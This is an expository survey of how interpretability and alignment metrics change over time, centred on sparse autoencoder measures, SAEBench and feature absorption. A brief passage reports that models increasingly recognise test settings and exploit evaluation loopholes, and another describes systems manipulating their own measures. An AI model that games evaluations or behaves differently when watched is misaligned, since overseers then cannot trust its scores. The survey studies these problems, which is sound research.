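# Changing metrics in interpretability and alignment research, and whether any has a record long enough for a trend

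## What a metric must provide before a trend can be drawn

In AI safety research, interpretability researchers try to find out how a trained model arrives at its outputs, and alignment researchers try to make models behave as people intend. Both groups publish progress metrics, which are numbers meant to show that a technique or a model has improved. A trend in such a metric can help forecast when a safety technique will be good enough to rely on, but only if the metric has measured the same thing at every date. Researchers in these fields have often replaced one metric with another, changed a metric but kept its name, or learned that a high score came from something they did not care about.

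### What the researchers are trying to measure

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and predicts what comes next. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. At each layer, the activations for each piece of a word form a long list, or vector. These vectors result from training rather than design, and nobody can read them directly.

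In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) count a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as monitoring it for signs of dangerous reasoning or editing its internal workings. No single number measures all of that. Alignment is similarly hard to measure. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) define it as making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and add that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. Developers score a model's behaviour in tests because they can observe it. They sometimes use automated behavioural audits, in which one AI model puts another through simulated scenarios and a third scores the results.

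The obvious way to read an activation would be one neuron (one entry of the vector) at a time. This fails because single neurons respond to several kinds of thing. A common explanation is superposition: a network can represent more features than its activation has dimensions, as long as each feature is present only rarely. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a small network with two steps, which Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, writes in a form equivalent to this:

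z = σ(Ex + b)  and  x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the activation. The encoder matrix E, the offset b and the nonlinear function σ turn x into a vector z, which is usually much longer than x and mostly zeros. The decoder matrix D and the offset c turn z into x̂, an approximation of x. Each entry of z is a latent, and each latent has its own column of D, which is the direction it contributes when active. Training reduces the reconstruction error, the difference between x and x̂, and penalises z for having too many active entries. Researchers report the average number of active latents as L0, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. They want few active latents because, as *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, sparsity encourages each one to stand for a specific concept that a person can understand.

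The two aims conflict because a code with more active latents can usually reconstruct the activation more accurately. Neither L0 nor reconstruction error measures whether the latents match anything meaningful. Chanin points out that the "true features" of a language model are unknown, so researchers fall back on proxy metrics, which are easily computed substitutes for what they want to measure.

To build a linear probe, a researcher chooses a concept, labels examples of it and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. The result is a direction in activation space associated with the concept. Because probes need labelled data, they find only what somebody thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that probes detect correlations, which may not be the variables the network uses. Probes have an advantage for measurement because their accuracy on labelled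 examples is a single number.

### Conditions for a usable series

A forecaster needs values of one metric at several dates, measured in a way that allows comparison. National statistical offices have long faced this requirement. Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam (2020), in *Measuring Discontinuities in Time Series Obtained with Repeated Sample Surveys*, note that the need for comparable figures is often an argument for leaving a survey process unchanged as long as possible, but that redesigns happen anyway and statisticians then need to quantify their effect.

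A metric's definition has to stay fixed, which is hard even for something as concrete as reconstruction. One way to judge reconstruction is to put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much worse the model gets. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test of this kind on GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million latents, after which the model's loss matched that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also cite a test on the much smaller GPT-2, where performance fell by 10% with autoencoders trained on task-specific data and by 40% with autoencoders trained on the full distribution. All three figures measure reconstruction quality, but they can't be plotted on the same axis.

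Safety concepts are even more loosely defined. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models (a benchmark is a set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them). About 78% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and alignment benchmarks, with targets such as "harmlessness", often fell in that group. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same assigned concept often ranked the models quite differently. Some of these benchmarks may be bad, or they may reflect different and equally defensible ideas of the concept. In either case, a forecaster cannot use a value from one to continue a trend line that began with another.

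The test material must also stay fixed, or researchers must rerun the old methods or models on the new material. Test questions that circulate for years can end up in training data. Rerunning on new material avoids this problem but requires the old models to still be available. When a benchmark modifies an older one, Bean and colleagues ask its makers to explain the changes and report performance on both. The thing under test can change as well. Casper and Mindermann observe that results may depend substantially on the tools, memory and surrounding software a model has during the evaluation, so a score that rises after evaluators add a tool may not reflect any improvement in the model.

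A metric also needs an estimate of its error. Suppose a model answers 80% of a test's 400 questions correctly. The standard error of that score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 2.8 points if their results are treated as independent, so chance alone would commonly produce gaps of up to 5.5 points. A rise from 80% to 83% would therefore not be enough to show improvement. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Interpretability metrics have further sources of error, including the random seed. Chanin requires that the same autoencoder get the same score on the same data whatever the seed.

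A metric also needs room for scores to improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach its ceiling. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is near 1 when the gap is near zero, 0.37 when the gap is one standard error, and 0.02 when it is two. On this measure, nearly half of 60 language model benchmarks showed saturation, and older ones did so more often.

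Because the index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, five models clustered at 30% would look as saturated as five clustered at 99%. Akhtar and colleagues recognize this and use the term "stagnation" for clustering that does not reflect the benchmark's limit. The distinction matters for forecasting because a stagnant series may start moving again when someone invents a better method, while a saturated one has no room left to improve. If the saturated benchmark was valid, its last values still show that models had learned to do the task.

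Finally, a metric needs evidence that its score follows the goal, which social scientists call construct validity. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the benchmarks came with any such evidence. Desai and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a social bias benchmark whose accuracy scores rank models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. BBQ is also often the only bias benchmark that companies report in recent model releases. Anyone who plotted BBQ accuracy from one release to the next might therefore mistake improving reasoning for falling bias.

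The model under test can itself contribute to the gap between its alignment score and its behavior in real use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If so, scores can improve even when behavior outside the test has not changed.

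### Four ways a series ends

Casper and Mindermann write that new capability benchmarks are regularly "introduced, improved on, gamed, and saturated". Four different events can end a line on a chart, and they affect the values already plotted in different ways.

| Event | Invented example | What becomes of the old values |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A laboratory drops its deception test after 2024 and reports a new one from 2025. | They stand, but nothing continues them. |
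| Redefinition under the same name | An "honesty score" counts false statements until March, and misleading omissions as well from April. | They stand, but the later values answer another question. |
| Saturation | Every new model scores between 98% and 99% on a refusal test. | They stand as a record of the rise, and new values add almost nothing. |
| Discovery that the score rewarded something else | Researchers find that models earned high harmlessness scores by giving very short answers. | They lose their meaning too, back to the first date. |

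Replacing a metric and redefining it both create a break, a point where the definition, test material, scorer or object measured changes, so that values on either side are not directly comparable. Redefinition is easier to miss because the name stays the same and the plotted line shows no gap. It happens in well-run statistics too. Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, changed how it derives people's labour status, which could cause breaks in its employment and unemployment series. It and the member states now publish break-free versions, which they could produce because the statisticians knew what had changed and still had the underlying survey data. Readers of AI research papers often have neither that knowledge nor the underlying data.

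### Goodhart's law

When a score turns out to reward something other than what it was meant to measure, the cause is often one that the economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975. Writing about British monetary policy, he remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down when somebody uses them for control. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Strathern in 1997. Taken literally, that version is too strong, and it would be more accurate to say that the measure "tends to stop being a good measure".

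How strongly Goodhart's law applies depends on the errors in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the real goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. When the discrepancies are normally distributed, the law is very weak. For example, if the goal and the discrepancy are independent and equally spread, a method that scores 4 points above average is expected to be 2 points above average on the real goal. The score exaggerates the improvement, but the method with the highest score still has the highest expected G. When the discrepancies are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not negligible, a higher M can go with a lower G among the very top scores, so that further effort to raise the measure does harm.

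*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms, following Manheim and Garrabrant. The regressional mechanism is the exaggeration just calculated, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. In the extremal mechanism, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. In the causal mechanism, the two are correlated, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers happen to be long, so selecting by a score that rewards length yields longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial mechanism, the system being measured manipulates the measure. The 2022 paper left this mechanism out because its models were not powerful enough for it. The loophole-seeking that Bengio and colleagues describe four years later suggests that manipulation is harder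 to dismiss for current alignment scores.

Interpretability researchers invoke Goodhart's law for two situations that they should keep separate. One concerns the training objective. Training a network means adjusting its parameters to lower a chosen number, so the measure is the target by construction, and training can produce any arrangement that lowers the number, including ones the designer never wanted. For example, Sharkey and colleagues argue that sparsity, which sparse autoencoders are trained to achieve, breaks down as a proxy for interpretability under enough optimisation pressure. One symptom they list is feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to fire on certain cases because a more specific latent has taken over its contribution. This would happen even if only one group trained autoencoders and never compared its results with anyone else's.

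In the other situation, the evaluation score is never used in training, but researchers optimise for it themselves. Chanin describes how this happens with autoencoder designs. Each group tests a small change, such as a different sparsity penalty or activation function, and uses proxy metrics to argue that it helps. Later work builds on whichever variant won. When the proxies are noisy or measure the wrong thing, the field gradually accumulates changes that improve the proxy scores but not necessarily the autoencoders. The published record can then overstate progress even if every autoencoder trained as its designer hoped.

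If the training objective has unwanted solutions, researchers need a different objective, and they need to examine the trained autoencoder with a test that was not used in training. Selecting designs by score is a separate problem, which requires repeated runs and a second metric that was not used to choose the winner. The two problems are easy to confuse because researchers train autoencoders to optimise reconstruction error and sparsity, then report the same measures as results and use them to choose designs.

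### The order of work

These checks are best done in order. The first is to record how each metric was defined, including what the researchers measured at each date, on which model, with what material and which scorer, because breaks can't be seen without that record. The second is to look for distortion in the trained object itself. The third is a comparison with simple methods such as linear probes, since a metric can rise for years while an older, simpler technique performs better. The fourth is to test the benchmark with repeated runs, random controls and cases where the right answer is known. It is worth checking the series for breaks only after these steps, including breaks that appear when a research programme changes its aims. Joining old and new metrics comes last because it relies on a link factor, the ratio between the new and old scores of the same item, which carries any error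 in either score into every value it converts.

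## Recording what was measured at each date: sparse autoencoders since 2023

The record starts with two papers from autumn 2023 that applied sparse autoencoders to small language models but judged the results differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual stream (the vector to which each layer of the network adds its output) of two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To score a latent, they had a language model read passages on which the latent was active, write a description, and use that description to predict the latent's activation on other passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. On average, latents scored higher than single neurons, random directions and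 two classical methods of decomposing data, though the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last.

A few weeks later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, decomposed the activations of a one-layer model's MLP, a block of 512 neurons that processes each position in the text separately. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They looked for a single metric to judge whether an autoencoder was working, but had "yet to find anything satisfactory". One candidate, the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, generally didn't track how interpretable the latents seemed to them. They settled on four guides: reading latents by hand, counting how many latents were alive and how often they fired, measuring reconstruction error, and using toy models whose true features they knew.

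They also reported how much of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions survived when the autoencoder's output took its place. The figure was 79% for the dictionary they studied most, which had 4,096 latents, and 94.5% for one with 131,072. They advised taking both figures with "a significant grain of salt", partly because they expected a long tail of features, so each further percentage point would need more and more latents.

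### The three standard numbers

Later papers mostly carried forward the numbers that a computer can produce without anyone reading a latent. For reconstruction error they usually report the mean squared error, or MSE (E stands for the average over many inputs):

MSE = E[‖x − x̂‖²]

The raw value depends on the scale of the activations: doubling every activation and its reconstruction quadruples the error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, therefore divided it by the error of always guessing the mean activation x̄:

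normalised MSE = E[‖x − x̂‖²] / E[‖x − x̄‖²]

A perfect autoencoder scores 0, and one no better than the constant guess scores 1. Some papers report one minus this ratio and call it explained variance.

L0 in the same notation, with z as the vector of latents, is:

L0 = E[number of i with zᵢ ≠ 0]

Loss recovered needs three runs of the language model on the same text. In each, researchers record the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the word that actually comes next. L is the loss of the untouched model, L_SAE the loss with x̂ in place of x, and L_ref the loss with some uninformative reference in place of x:

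loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_ref − L)

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses two metrics from Bricken and colleagues, L0 and loss recovered. It measures loss recovered against a baseline of the zero vector, so an autoencoder that always outputs zero scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%.

Researchers then designed new autoencoders to improve these numbers. Training cannot lower L0 directly, because a count does not change smoothly, so the 2023 autoencoders penalised the sum of the latents' activations instead. That penalty also makes active latents weaker than they should be. In the simplest case, where a latent's correct value is 1 and training minimises (1 − f)² + f, the best activation f is 1/2. The Gated autoencoder of April 2024 decides whether a latent is active separately from estimating how strongly,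 and penalises only the decision. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that it needed about half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. Gao and colleagues kept only the k largest latents and set the rest to zero (the TopK design), which fixes L0 in advance. The JumpReLU design, from another 2024 paper led by Rajamanoharan, zeroes every latent below a learned threshold. The paper's title presents the design as a way to improve "reconstruction fidelity".

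The Gated paper also reports a small double-blind study in which human raters found the latents of Gated and older autoencoders similarly interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues could not conclusively tell whether either was better. Because the automatic scores showed a clear gain in sparsity, this was an early sign that autoencoders could improve on those scores without becoming more interpretable.

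### One name, several definitions

The formula for loss recovered has barely changed since 2023, but readers need to know how L_ref was computed to interpret a score. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rising to 2.2 with the SAE inserted and to 10.0 with the activation set to zero. Loss recovered is then 1 − 0.2/8.0, or 97.5%. If the activation is instead replaced with its mean, which disturbs the model less, the loss might rise only to 6.0, and the same SAE would score 1 − 0.2/4.0, or 95%. A reader who saw both figures in successive papers could wrongly conclude that the newer autoencoder loses twice as much.

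Even when studies all use the zero reference, their scores are not comparable if they insert the SAE at different places in the network, because the reference loss depends on the location. Setting the residual stream to zero removes everything the earlier layers have computed, while setting one MLP to zero removes only that block's contribution. If zeroing the MLP raised the loss from 2.0 to only 2.5, an autoencoder that added the same 0.2 would score 60%. The 79% that Bricken and colleagues reported for an MLP therefore does not belong in the same trend as the later scores in the high nineties for residual streams.

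Gao and colleagues objected to the zero reference because removing the residual stream is so harmful that even a poor reconstruction can score well. Their GPT-4 autoencoder, which Sharkey and colleagues cite, scored 98.2% on the zero-reference measure despite the tenfold drop in equivalent computing power. Gao and colleagues proposed this compute equivalent as a more natural metric. Others report the plain difference L_SAE − L, which *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* lists as "Delta LM Loss". In the example, this difference is 0.2 whatever the reference. The zero-reference version has stayed in use, and *ProtSAE* (2025) applies it to language models trained on proteins.

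Explained variance has the same problem in a less visible form. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) computes it from the full squared error:

1 − E[‖x − x̂‖²] / Var(x)

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error instead:

1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

Each Var is a sum over all entries of the vector. Suppose an autoencoder reproduces every variation in the activations, but all its reconstructions are off by the same constant vector. If that vector has a squared length of 2 and the activations have a total variance of 10, the full-error formula gives 80%, while the variance formula gives 100% because a constant has no variance. Training usually removes most of a constant error, so the gap is probably small on text like the training data, but it could grow on other text.

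Even L0 has variants. It usually counts every nonzero latent, but *Feature Starvation* counts a latent only if its activation exceeds a small threshold. If 60 latents are nonzero on a typical input and 20 of them fall below the threshold, L0 is 40 instead of 60, so the same autoencoder looks a third sparser.

### Why one curve cannot be laid over another

The usual chart in these papers plots reconstruction error, or loss recovered, against L0. Each autoencoder is one point, and a better design gives a curve with less error at every level of sparsity. The comparison is fair when one team trains all the designs on the same model, layer and data. The axes are not comparable across papers, so overlaying their curves would not give a reliable trend over several years.

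The width of the dictionary, meaning the number of latents in it, affects how much information an autoencoder can carry at a given L0. An autoencoder with 65,536 latents has 16 times as many candidates for each active latent as one with 4,096, which adds 4 bits of information per active latent. With 32 active latents, the wider dictionary can therefore carry about 128 more bits about each activation at the same L0. Gao and colleagues make the same point in general terms and conclude that comparing errors across widths is not fair. In the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent could get the best possible score without explaining anything, because it could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own entry.

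Changing the model also moves the curve. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on models of different sizes built like GPT-4, with 32 latents active each time, and found that larger models needed more latents in total to reach the same error. An unchanged technique would therefore seem to get worse as laboratories moved to larger models, unless researchers also widened the dictionaries, which brings back the problem of width. The meaning of L0 also depends on the model, because reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches the number of dimensions. An L0 of 100 is about a fifth of the 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M's residual stream and about a tenth of the 1,024 in Pythia-410M's.

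Normalising the error does not fully solve this. A personal blog post, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), reports that in the middle layers, at fixed sparsity, explained variance can rise with model size while the inserted autoencoder preserves the model's behaviour less well. It attributes this to the denominator, the variance of the activations, changing with scale. The post has not been scrutinised as a published paper would be, but the mechanism is plausible, because if the variance grows faster than the error, explained variance rises even though the error has grown.

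Researchers train on different layers for similar reasons. Gao and colleagues used a layer five-sixths of the way through the GPT-4 models and three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small, while others use the middle. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to connect their results to the older work by training on GELU-1L, a one-layer model that they call the closest direct comparison to the one Bricken and colleagues used. But GELU-1L is a different model with a different activation function, so readers can use it to compare old and new designs, but it does not extend the 2023 series.

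### Errors of equal size with unequal effects

Reconstruction error treats all errors of the same length alike. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether such errors also affect the model's output equally. He replaced an activation with its SAE reconstruction and, separately, with a random point at the same distance from the original, then used KL divergence to measure how far each replacement shifted the model's next-word probabilities. The SAE's errors shifted them considerably more than random errors of the same size. He called the SAE's errors pathological, because a method that finds the directions a model uses should not make errors that are worse than random ones.

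Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test on about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and confirmed the result for Gurnee's kind of random error, which is equally likely to point in any direction. They doubted that this was the right comparison, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and an evenly random error largely doesn't reflect this. So they built errors from the difference between two real activations, or between two artificial ones with the same pattern of variation, and scaled them to the same length as the SAE's errors. The SAE's errors and these new ones generally had similar effects, which were nearly equal at layer 6, though the comparison varied a good deal from layer to layer.

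This doesn't invalidate Gurnee's measurement, but whether the errors count as "pathological" depends on the baseline he chose, much as a loss-recovered score depends on L_ref. The more useful result for a forecaster is that two errors of the same length can damage the model's output by very different amounts, which both studies found. A falling reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the SAE preserves more of the model's behaviour, unless someone measures the behaviour too.

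The errors also have structure. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, first released in 2024, found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector, and that larger autoencoders made large errors on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. If the remaining error is concentrated in the same passages, a further drop in average error may be weak evidence that a particular concept has become readable.

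### Looking for a test closer to the goal

By mid-2024 several groups were measuring something other than the curve. Gao and colleagues wrote that the end goal was to find features useful for applications, and added three measures to the loss after insertion:

- They trained a one-latent classifier for each of 61 labelled tasks, such as sentiment, to see whether the dictionary contained features they expected to find.
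- They looked for simple text patterns that predict when a latent fires, and checked both how many real activations the pattern caught and how many false ones it added.
- They switched off single latents and measured what share of the possible next words this affected. The figure was 10–14% for latents in GPT-2 small, against 60% for single channels of the residual stream.

The pattern test was a response to a weakness in automated interpretability scores, which depend far more on catching real activations than on avoiding false ones. If a latent fired only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", a description that covered every "stop" would still earn a high score. No setting of L0, the number of active latents, was best on all three measures. As L0 increased, simple patterns explained the latents less well, but the classifiers did better and switching off a latent had narrower effects.

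Other researchers turned to cases with known answers. A 2024 paper led by Adam Karvonen trained autoencoders on models that play board games, where the state of the board supplies a list of true features, and measured what proportion of them the autoencoders had learned. In the same year, Makelov, Lange and Nanda used a task in which the model completes sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to". Earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2 small performs this task, and the three used that knowledge to build supervised dictionaries and compare unsupervised ones against them. Both tests are closer to the goal than reconstruction error. But the board-game metrics do not apply to language models, and the supervised dictionaries require someone to have solved the task beforehand, so neither could become a general metric.

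### SAEBench

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tried to standardize these measurements by combining eight metrics in one suite. They trained and evaluated over 200 autoencoders, covering seven architectures, dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and L0 values from about 20 to 1,000. They used activations from the middle layers of Pythia-160M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. They trained every autoencoder on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, which removes most of the obstacles to comparison described above.

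| Metric | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Insert the SAE's output into the model and compare the loss with a zero reference, reporting L0 alongside |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent, then count how often it correctly picks the passages that activate it |
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier for a labelled concept on only the one, two or five most relevant latents |
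| Feature absorption | Measure how much of a simple concept, such as "starts with S", other latents carry in place of the main ones |
| RAVEL | Alter latents so that the model places Paris in Japan, and check that it still says Parisians speak French |
| Unlearning | Suppress latents linked to dangerous biology, and check that the model fails those questions but still answers others |
| Spurious correlation removal | Start with a classifier of professions that leans on gender, switch off a few gender latents, and see how far it improves |
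| Targeted probe perturbation | Switch off the latents for one class, and check that only that class's classifier suffers |

Some of these metrics kept their names while their definitions changed. In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues scored automated interpretability as a correlation. In SAEBench it is the accuracy of a judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 14 passages per latent, 10 of them chosen at random. If none of those 10 activates the latent, a judge that always answers "no" is right on 10 of 14, or 71%. Bricken and colleagues, who used correlation, gave a constant guess a score of zero. A reader who plotted a 2023 score next to a 2025 one would see a large rise caused by the change in scoring rule. Sparse probing also changed, from the classifier's loss on 61 tasks to its accuracy on 35.

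The main finding was that gains on the standard proxy metrics did not reliably carry over to the others. At L0 below 100, BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, had the best loss recovered and the original ReLU design had the worst. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several levels of detail at once, came fifth of seven on loss recovered but led on five of the eight metrics in the usual range of sparsity. Of two mid-ranked designs, Gated SAEs did better on loss recovered, while p-annealing SAEs, which use a different sparsity penalty, did better on absorption.

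Increasing dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally raised loss recovered and automated interpretability scores for every architecture. But absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and spurious correlation removal got worse for most. Someone who tracked only the two older metrics, loss recovered and automated interpretability, would have recorded steady progress from larger dictionaries.

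This shows that the metrics disagree, but it doesn't show which of them is right. The supervised tests cover only concepts for which labelled data exist, a small fraction of what any dictionary contains. Sparse probing scores barely differed between architectures. Karvonen and colleagues describe some of the results as noisy, and they advise against merging the eight scores into one because the weights would be arbitrary. In 2026 Chanin audited six of the suite's evaluations.

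The suite also does not make scores comparable across language models. The reconstruction trends were similar on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, but Matryoshka's advantage on spurious correlation removal was missing on the smaller model, perhaps because that model represents the concepts more weakly. *SAEBench* (2024), the project's web page on Neuronpedia, cautions that most of the metrics are meant for comparing different SAEs on the same model.

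### Additions in 2026

Some of the newest proposals return to the toy models of 2023 on a larger scale. *SynthSAEBench* provides artificial activations made from known features, so researchers can compare a dictionary directly with the features it should recover. One of its metrics pairs latents one to one with true features and averages the absolute cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. This measures feature recovery directly, whereas reconstruction error is only a proxy for it. The results apply to real language models provided that their activations resemble the artificial ones.

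*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* proposes training autoencoders from different random seeds and comparing their dictionaries, a check that does not require knowing the true features. When computing power is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the dictionary directions still fail to reproduce from one seed to the next.

None of these metrics has comparable values spanning a year. The longest runs come from re-scoring, in which one team trains older and newer designs under the same conditions. Gao and colleagues did this for designs from October 2023 to June 2024. Karvonen and colleagues did it for designs from April to December 2024, including a ReLU baseline that follows Anthropic's revised training recipe of April 2024 rather than the 2023 original. The last column below is inferred from which set-ups match.

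| Metric | Earliest use in these papers | Stated reason for replacing or supplementing it | Longest run of comparable values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error at a given L0 | 2023, Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues | Wider dictionaries lower it automatically, and a meaningless dictionary can score perfectly | About eight months of designs, re-scored by Gao and colleagues |
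| Loss recovered, zero reference | 2023, Bricken and colleagues | Removing the residual stream is so harmful that poor reconstructions score well | About eight months of designs, re-scored by Karvonen and colleagues |
| Automated interpretability | 2023, Cunningham and colleagues | It rewards overly broad descriptions and struggles to separate architectures | The same eight months, for the accuracy version only |
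| Compute equivalent of the loss | 2024, Gao and colleagues | None stated; SAEBench uses loss recovered | One published value, 10% for GPT-4 |
| One-latent probing | 2024, Gao and colleagues | It is noisy and assumes which features are natural | The same eight months, for SAEBench's 35 tasks |
| Share of board-game features found | 2024, the earlier paper led by Karvonen | It does not apply to language models | One paper |
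| Match with supervised dictionaries | 2024, Makelov, Lange and Nanda | It needs knowledge of each task in advance | One paper |
| SAEBench's disentanglement tests | 2024–2025, Karvonen and colleagues | Labelled concepts cover few latents, and some results are noisy | The same eight months, within one language model |
| Match with synthetic features | 2026, *SynthSAEBench* | None yet | Too new for a run |

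## Checking whether optimisation has distorted the result: feature absorption

Training optimises reconstruction error and sparsity directly, so good scores on them can mean either that the latents match the model's features or that training produced another arrangement that scores just as well. Feature absorption is one such alternative, and it is simple enough to work through by hand.

### How a reward for sparsity produces absorption

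A specific feature c, such as "is the word *short*", may occur only when a general feature p, such as "starts with S", also occurs. If their directions are orthogonal unit vectors and c is present in 10% of the cases of p, then whenever p occurs, the activation is p 90% of the time and p + c 10% of the time.

Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for each feature, no offsets, and the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. Two different sets of weights rebuild both inputs perfectly:

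| | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights, general latent | p | p − c |
| Encoder weights, specific latent | c | √2 · c |
| Decoder direction, general latent | p | p |
| Decoder direction, specific latent | c | (p + c)/√2 |
| Activations on input p | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on input p + c | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Average number of active latents (L0) | 1.1 | 1.0 |
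| Average sum of activations (L1) | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Cases of p that the general latent misses | none | 10% |

In the absorbing dictionary, the general latent's encoder weights give 1 on the input p but 1 − 1 = 0 on p + c, so the latent does not activate on p + c and the specific latent supplies both directions. The L1 penalty, which the 2023 autoencoders used in place of a count, falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × √2, or about 1.04. The factor √2 appears because the decoder direction must have length 1. Without this constraint, training could push L1 towards zero by making activations tiny and decoder directions long.

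Since the two dictionaries reconstruct equally well, any sparsity penalty, however small, favours the absorbing one. Anyone who inspected the general latent by reading the passages that activate it would see only words beginning with S, and so would not notice the word it misses.

Designs such as TopK have no L1 penalty, but they also favour absorption. If only one latent can be active per input, the faithful dictionary must drop one of the two directions whenever the input is p + c. This produces a squared error of 1 in 10% of cases, or 0.1 on average, while the absorbing dictionary still has no error.

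Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave the phenomenon its name and proved a more general version of this result. They let a number δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), with encoder weights p − δc for the general latent and decoder direction c + δp for the specific one. Reconstruction is perfect at every δ. If both features occur together with probability p₁₁, and the general one occurs alone with probability p₁₀, the expected L1 is

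L1 = p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

This falls steadily as δ rises, provided the two features sometimes occur together. The proof does not rescale the specific latent's decoder direction to length 1, so on the example above it would give an L1 of 1.00 at full absorption instead of 1.04. With decoder directions of length 1, the L1 on inputs containing both features is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily, from 2 with no absorption to 1.41 at full absorption.

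The proof compares weights within one family but does not show that training will move along that family. Toy models help by showing what training does in a simple case. Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four features at right angles to each other, one present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each, and trained an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature. When one rare feature could occur only alongside the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both, and the rare feature's latent included the common feature's direction instead. The other two latents still matched one feature each.

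They then let the strength of the common feature vary. With both features at strength 1, the general latent fired at 0.22 and the specific latent at 1.27, as the corrected formula gives for δ = 0.78 (1 − 0.78 = 0.22 and √(1 + 0.78²) = 1.27). Absorption is partial here because the specific latent adds the two directions in a fixed ratio, and the general latent has to fire weakly to make up any shortfall. When the common feature's strength dropped to 0.75, there was no shortfall and the general latent stopped firing. A milder form of absorption also appeared when the specific feature sometimes occurred on its own.

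### The first-letter experiment

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using the first letter of words, because spelling settles the correct answer. If a latent doesn't activate on a word that starts with S, that counts as a miss however the latent is interpreted. Gemma-2-2B can also do the task, usually naming the first letter correctly after a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T".

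They trained a linear probe for each letter on the residual stream at the word's position, then picked the latent whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe. Most of the autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Letter latents in the sparser autoencoders were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while those in the denser ones caught most words but also fired on wrong ones.

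One latent in layer 3 looked like a good detector of words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of true cases caught, was 0.81 out of 1. The latent fired on a string of S-words but not on "short". Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction was about a fifth as well aligned with the S probe as the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

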